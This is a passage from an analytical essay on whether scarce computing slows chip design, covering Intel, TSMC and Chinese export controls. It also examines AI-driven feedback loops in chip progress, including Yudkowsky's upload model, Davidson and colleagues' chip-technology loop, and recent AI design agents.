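TSMC could buy the same processors as Intel and much of the same design software, so if slow processors had been holding back the industry, they should have held back TSMC too. But it began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, with a density close to that of Intel's 10 nm, and moved on to 5 nm in 2020. It made more cautious choices at 7 nm, including wires slightly farther apart than Intel's, and its large volume of phone chips gave its engineers many wafers to learn from. These differences can explain TSMC's progress without a difference in compute, although one remains possible because TSMC hasn't published how much it used.

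Better simulation might still have shown Intel that its target was too ambitious, but it would have needed models that could predict defects. Running the same models on a bigger cluster would have produced the same wrong answer sooner. In JEITA's 2008 survey, far more TCAD users wanted models that could predict defects than had them.

Intel's designers had to wait for its factories. Harris had imagined the opposite, a company so short of compute that its new factories might sit idle while designers caught up. In 2021 Intel released a desktop processor whose core it had first designed for 10 nm and then reworked for 14 nm. More compute could have made the reworking easier, but the 10 nm process still wouldn't have been ready.

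Intel also had design problems. It developed Sapphire Rapids, which went through at least twelve revisions, in the years when its design-computing capacity was tripling. So plentiful compute didn't guarantee a working process or a correct chip, but we can't tell from Intel's history what would have happened with half as much.

### Chinese chipmakers under export controls

Export controls come closer to taking compute away. If the feedback loop were strong and computing power for design were scarce, Chinese companies should have struggled first to design new chips. If manufacturing were the tighter limit, they should have designs they can't make well or in large numbers.

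US controls on selling chip design software to China have had little visible effect on the flow of new Chinese designs. In late May 2025 the US government told the three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, to stop selling to China, and it lifted the restriction in early July. That was too short to delay projects that last years, especially as engineers could keep using the software they already had. Huawei's access to American design tools has been restricted since 2019, but it has continued to release new phone and AI processors.

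The limits on advanced chips so far show little about what would happen to a company that lost half its design computing. They mainly cover AI processors, while most logic simulation and layout still runs on ordinary server processors. A Chinese design team may therefore have nearly as much useful compute as it would without them. This could change as more design software moves to GPUs.

The constraint is easiest to see in manufacturing. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy EUV machines, and the alternative, printing fine layers in several passes, has the drawbacks that Stokel-Walker described. Intel had similar trouble at 10 nm, even though it was far freer to buy equipment. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. He had an interest in presenting the controls as effective,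 but his estimate was of how many chips Huawei could manufacture, not whether it could design them.

The lack of manufacturing tools may be hiding other limits. A company that can't get access to a 3 nm process has no reason to design a 3 nm chip, so nobody finds out whether it has the software and computers to design one. Huawei's progress shows that a capable company with restricted software can keep designing chips for the nodes available to it. But Huawei may have used more engineers or taken longer than it would have without the restrictions.

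### The shortage of 2026

No public evidence seems to show that the memory and server shortage of 2026 has delayed a chip's design. No large chipmaker appears to have blamed a late tapeout on a lack of servers, or to have published how much the shortage added to its design costs. Writing for Synopsys in July 2026, Gooch lists infrastructure costs and the length of design cycles among managers' worries, but attributes these worries to more complex products and doesn't mention a shortage.

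Even a strong feedback loop would probably not have had a visible effect yet. Companies kept the machines they had, and a chip whose design began in 2026 may not go on sale before 2029. Suppose a company needs 30% more capacity each year, as Intel expects to, and can't buy any new machines for a year. It ends the year with 77% of the capacity it needs. If that gap lasted for a whole 36-month project, the project would finish about six weeks late with a compute share of 12%, or nearly three months late with a share of 25%. Either delay would be hard to distinguish from the usual ones.

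The extra cost would be modest for a company like Intel. Servers made up 35.5% of its design-computing costs in 2024, so doubling server prices would eventually raise those costs by about a third. If design computing takes 2.6% of research spending, total research spending would rise by less than 1%. A start-up that rents its computers could suffer more, particularly if cloud providers gave priority to AI customers in the weeks before its tapeout.

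## Would the loop be stronger if AI systems did the design work?

A faster computer shortens human engineers' wait for results, but it doesn't make them think faster. An AI system that designs chips runs on chips itself, so better hardware could speed up its thinking as well as its simulations. Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that engineers who run on computers would create a much stronger loop than engineers who merely use them.

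### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky imagined researchers who were uploads, human minds copied into software, running on the chips their own factories produced. This gave him a simple case to calculate, though he didn't think it was realistic. It also leaves out smarter researchers, since the uploads only think faster.

Let s be the speed of computers, and choose the unit of time so that s grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in each unit. With human researchers, s = e^t, where t is calendar time. Yudkowsky thought that progress depends on how long researchers have worked, so he replaced t with y, the time they have experienced, and wrote s = e^y. For people, y and t are the same, so the historical record fits both versions equally well.

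For uploads they differ. When computers are twice as fast, uploads live through two years in one calendar year. In general,

dy/dt = s = e^y

Dividing by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant. Therefore

y = −ln(C − t), and s = 1/(C − t)

The speed grows without limit as t approaches C. If the uploads start at human speed and computers double in speed with every 18 months of research, C is about 26 months.

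It is easier to see why in steps. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never reaches 36 months. (The equation gives 26 because the uploads speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling to finish.)

Infinite speed is physically impossible, so at least one assumption must be false. Yudkowsky assumed that technology was still far from physical limits and that robots would give the researchers hands and senses that sped up along with their minds. He also assumed that customers and investors would run on the chips, so that the rest of the economy kept up. He thought uploads could think faster on parallel processors because brains are already highly parallel.

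Suppose a technical obstacle would have held up human researchers from 2020 to 2030. Uploads who started in 2008 would reach it after their speed had doubled eight times. They would then be thinking 256 times as fast as people, and would get past it in about two weeks. A permanent physical limit, however, would stop the growth in speed.

Slow equipment would matter more than a temporary obstacle would. If experiments and factories set the pace of research and never get faster, dy/dt is constant, and computers improve at the old exponential rate however fast the researchers think. If equipment doubles in speed with every ten years of research instead of every 18 months, growth is still explosive, but it takes about 14 years to reach infinite speed instead of 26 months.

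Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, the loop easily passes the windfall test. Uploads given chips that are six doublings better, but no new knowledge, progress 64 times as fast, so the elasticity of pace with respect to compute is 1. Hanson objected that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky replied that feeding a process back into itself doesn't always produce an explosion, and can even slow growth if the returns are poor enough.

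Simulation is one reason to expect poorer returns. The equation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of the researchers' own time. But if each new chip needs twice as much simulation and the computers running it are twice as fast, the simulation takes the same calendar time as before. For researchers who think 64 times as fast as people, a one-month simulation would take more than five years of their own time.

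### A month of simulation in every year

The critic in the 2012 discussion doubted that simulation limited Intel, but thought it might well limit an AI. If each year of progress needs a full month of computer time, that month remains even after all the human time is removed, so progress on fixed hardware can speed up at most 12-fold.

Better hardware changes the bound only if computers improve faster than the simulation work grows. In the earlier model, this requires a, the exponent linking simulation work to the number of transistors, to be below 1. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's equation. If a is 1, progress remains exponential, with a doubling every two months instead of every two years. A company could also shorten the month by buying more machines, to the extent that the work can be split among them.

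The same reasoning applies to the 36-month design cycle. Suppose AI speeds up everything except waiting for simulations and other design computing. The table uses two compute shares from the earlier model: the rough 12% from Foster's survey and the illustrative 25%.

| Speed of design work apart from waiting | Cycle, starting from a 12% share | New compute share | Cycle, starting from a 25% share | New compute share |
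| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed | 36 months | 12% | 36 months | 25% |
| 10 times | 7.5 months | 58% | 11.7 months | 77% |
| 100 times | 4.6 months | 93% | 9.3 months | 97% |
| Instant | 4.3 months | 100% | 9 months | 100% |

If AI systems did the design work at 100 times human speed, halving the compute would nearly double the length of the cycle. Harris's claim that cycle length scales closely with compute would then be almost exactly right, though it is much too strong for human engineers.

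That covers only the design cycle. If the chip then needs another 12 months of manufacturing and testing before production, thinking 100 times as fast would shorten the 25% project from 48 months to only about 21. AI could shorten some of the testing, but each new batch of wafers would still take months.

### The chip-technology loop

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the most developed recent account of AI improving chips, a process they call the chip-technology feedback loop. In the central case, AI does all the thinking in the research departments of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The same number of factories then produces better chips, which run more and better AI, which does more research. They treat building extra factories as a separate loop because it needs robots.

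They expect AI to automate research on its own software first. Chip research is more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't develop AI. Ideas are also harder to test automatically, because the experiments happen in the physical world.

The chip-technology loop also has a delay of many months. A factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but the design has little effect on the world's compute until many chips have been made. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about a year to make as many new chips as already exist. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer, since ASML has to build the machines and chipmakers have to install them.

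The loop accelerates if a number that Davidson and colleagues call r is above 1. This number is how many times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose 200 units of accumulated effort produce 20 units of output a year, and a tenth of it, 2 units, goes back into research. Effort then grows by 1% a year. When effort reaches 400 units, it still grows by 1% a year if output has doubled once, to 40. If output has doubled twice, to 80, effort grows by 2% a year.

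A companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), estimates r for chips. Output here means the amount of calculation a dollar buys, not the number of transistors.

- Historical data suggest about five doublings of compute per dollar for each doubling of all research inputs.
- If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, doubling it alone gives about three.
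- More compute also lets developers train more capable AI, which might raise the figure to about six.
- Easy improvements run out over time, which perhaps lowers it to four.

They lower their estimate of r a little further because experts think current chips are approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect it to be "comfortably above 1". They put the chance that this loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at "very roughly" 65%, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. They estimate that chip technology could improve about a million-fold before reaching physical limits, so any acceleration would eventually end.

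### When only the labor grows

The step from five to three is the weakest part of this estimate when it is applied to simulation. It assumes that doubling research labor, with the same laboratories and simulators, always has 60% of the effect of doubling everything. That is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but if it held for changes of any size, a million times as much AI labor would produce about 4,000 times as much research with no additional equipment. That is hard to believe when the ideas need testing.

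Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 gives the constant 60%. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. As an example between the two, take an elasticity of 0.5. Research effort, compared with its starting level, is then

1/(0.6/L + 0.4)

where L is the amount of AI labor compared with the original human labor, and everything else stays constant.

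| AI labor (L) | Research effort, elasticity 1 | Research effort, elasticity 0.5 | r, elasticity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With an elasticity of 1, r stays at 3. With 0.5, r falls to 1 once AI supplies six times the original labor, and research effort can never exceed 2.5 times its starting level. If r is twice as high because extra compute also improves the AI, it falls to 1 at 13.5 times the original labor instead. So the estimate of five doublings doesn't carry over to a world in which only AI labor grows, because the historical data come from decades when researchers, equipment and computers all improved together.

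Simulation speed probably wouldn't stay fixed, though, because the loop produces better chips, which can run both simulators and AI. Wafer experiments are harder to speed up, so Davidson and colleagues' argument is stronger for chip design than for process development. They reply that the fastest parts of the loop will be automated first and that AI will then find ways to shorten the slower ones. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much shorter the slower parts would become.

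Nobody seems to have measured how well researchers and compute substitute for each other in chip research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity of substitution for AI research from limited data on research compute and wages, and the results depend heavily on the model. In the baseline model, researchers and compute substitute well for each other. In an alternative that allows for the growing size of leading experiments, the elasticity is about zero, so extra thinking achieves little without extra compute. Chip verification looks more like the alternative, because engineers have to test each new chip at its full size.

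Other work on AI research does not settle whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop the acceleration. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves out this possibility. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think researchers may find ways around compute-heavy experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is less optimistic, arguing that when experiments are scarce, an AI researcher is worth running only if its ideas are better than those of the best people.

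Better ideas could solve the problem for chips too. An AI that chose its experiments well could get more from each simulation or wafer, just as the best engineer and algorithm together roughly halved the cost of finding an etching recipe in the Lam Research contest. But that gain comes from better judgment, and Yudkowsky imagined uploads that were only faster.

### What design agents do now

AI agents can already take a small chip from a written description to a finished layout. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system from the start-up Verkor that designed a simple processor from a 219-word document in 12 hours. The system wrote the hardware code and the tests, compared the processor's behavior with a trusted model, found the causes of failures and revised the design until its signals arrived on time.

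The processor reached 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to a 2011 Intel Celeron's. The layout was for ASAP7, a research model of a 7 nm node that no factory runs, so no one could manufacture the chip as laid out.

People still had to say exactly what they wanted. Without a stated limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. It also once wrongly reasoned, as a programmer might, that code with fewer dependent lines would make a faster circuit. Reports from the timing tools eventually led it to correct such errors. Krishna and colleagues expect experienced architects to remain essential.

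The system used a lot of computing to make up for its weak judgment. It took each of several arrangements all the way to a layout and compared the results, instead of working out beforehand which would be fastest.

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version had designed an accelerator for language models in 80 hours. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and implements a method Google had announced less than two months earlier for compressing a language model's working memory. Much of the work went into debugging small numerical differences from the reference software, because any of them could have come from a design error.

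The team had few simulation servers, so the system could test the accelerator on a complete language model only with a context of 64 tokens (pieces of text). Krishna and colleagues write that an emulator or a server farm could have allowed larger tests, for example with 32,000 tokens, or 500 times as many. The project went ahead with less testing, as the human teams before it had.

Krishna and colleagues forecast in *Design Conductor* that systems like theirs will let teams tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. This sixfold speedup is possible on the same computers only if teams now spend less than 17% of the schedule waiting for computers. If waiting takes up 12% of a 36-month project, it lasts 4.3 months, which leaves 1.7 months of a six-month schedule for everything else. If it takes up 25%, the team would need more compute or less simulation to finish in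 six months. Krishna and colleagues also expect teams to carry many designs through to layout at once, which would multiply the simulation work.

The agents in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) worked under closer supervision. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as having the CPU run several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents wrote and checked the code. A coordinating agent gave each worker a task and a compute allowance, and the workers used 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and four runs on a real circuit board.

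Agents also do better with the right tools. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents described circuits in a higher-level language, software translated the descriptions into hardware code, and the agents refined the result. Across 11 tasks, these designs were on average 2.6 times as fast as those that agents wrote directly in hardware code.

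AI systems make many mistakes in design work, however, which increases the need for verification. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) reports that hardware code that language models write directly from a specification still often fails to work correctly. *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, in The Information, reports that the best agent on a difficult chip-design test from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and scored only 16.6%.

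The established tool companies Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens also sell agents, but these still rely on older design tools, Downing reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). Synopsys plans to make seven specialized agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

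### A large chip in nine months

The best evidence from a full-size commercial chip is Jalapeño, a processor for running language models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken the chip from initial design to tapeout in nine months. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip of this kind.

In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI writes that AI helped its engineers explore possible implementations and check designs sooner. AI also improved the arithmetic circuits, so more computing power fit on the chip.

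OpenAI doesn't say how many months this saved, and it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its hardware and software teams. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. The project's length also depends on the starting date, and SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tapeout. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview for investors, claims that AI is cutting design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. It cites Jalapeño, but one unusually fast project can't establish that claim.

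Jalapeño brings Yudkowsky's distinction closer to practice. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, and its second generation is well into development. If OpenAI's models run on the first chip while they help design later ones, they will do some of that design work on hardware they helped create.

### Layout tools and learned simulators

The best-known attempt to automate layout with AI led to a dispute that is partly about compute. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that its method, later named AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. The program places the blocks one at a time, receives a score based on estimates such as wire length, and learns from many attempts.

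Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques usually did better. One of these was simulated annealing, which the TimberWolf program had used for the 386. Google's team replied that the critics had not first trained the program on other chips and had used far less compute than the original work. A shortage of compute would make these layouts noticeably worse if Google is right, but if the critics are right, designers could switch to an older technique and lose little. Despite the dispute, investors have valued Ricursive, a company founded by AlphaChip's creators, at $4 billion, according to Huxiu.

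AI can also replace some simulations with quick predictions. Engineers run a simulator many times, train a model on the results, and use the model to reject poor designs before simulating the promising ones. Suppose a team has 10,000 candidates and each simulation takes an hour. If it simulates 1,000 to train the model and then the 100 with the best predictions, it needs 1,100 hours of simulation and a little time for training, instead of 10,000 hours.

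In the imec mask tests, the AI model partly replaced ordinary simulation. Its starting masks cut the running time by about 40%, but simulation still had to finish the correction.

Predictions are much less useful for finding rare bugs, because a model learns from cases that engineers have already simulated, and engineers doing verification need to find bugs in unusual cases that nobody has tried. Even if a model predicts that a multiplier is probably correct, engineers still need a proof.

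### More simulation or less?

The effect on demand for simulation depends on what the AI does.

| Use of AI | Demand for simulation | If compute is short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing hardware code | Higher, because each version needs checking | Finished code waits for tests, or gets fewer of them |
| Completing many alternative designs | Much higher | The team tries fewer designs and may build a worse chip |
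| Debugging | Mixed, with fewer blind reruns but more fixes to test | Agents take longer to find the causes of failures |
| Predicting simulation results | Lower for each candidate | The team relies more on predictions |

Even a tool that reduces the simulation needed for each candidate design can increase the total, because a team may decide to consider many more candidates. Current AI agents mostly add to the demand for simulation, because they write and revise code quickly and depend on simulators and timing tools to catch their mistakes.

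Replacing human thinking with AI would also make compute a much larger part of research budgets. If design computing accounts for half of Intel's IT budget, it takes about 2.6% of the company's research spending. If people's thinking makes up 60% of research costs, as Davidson and colleagues assume, and a chipmaker spent the same amount on AI instead, compute would take about 63% of the budget. By the earlier reasoning from budget shares, the elasticity of progress with respect to compute would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.63. If that elasticity held for a large change, halving compute would stretch a 24-month generation to 37 months, compared with about 25 months with human engineers.

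If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, and the company didn't use the savings to buy more of it, compute's share would be about 19% and the generation would take 27 months. Both figures assume that AI has replaced all the human thinking, which is far from true today.

The effect would also depend on which kind of computer was scarce. A shortage of AI chips would mostly slow the agents' writing and debugging, while a shortage of ordinary servers would mostly slow the testing. For now, a chipmaker that can't get enough AI compute can give the work back to its engineers, but a company that no longer employed them would have to wait for more compute.
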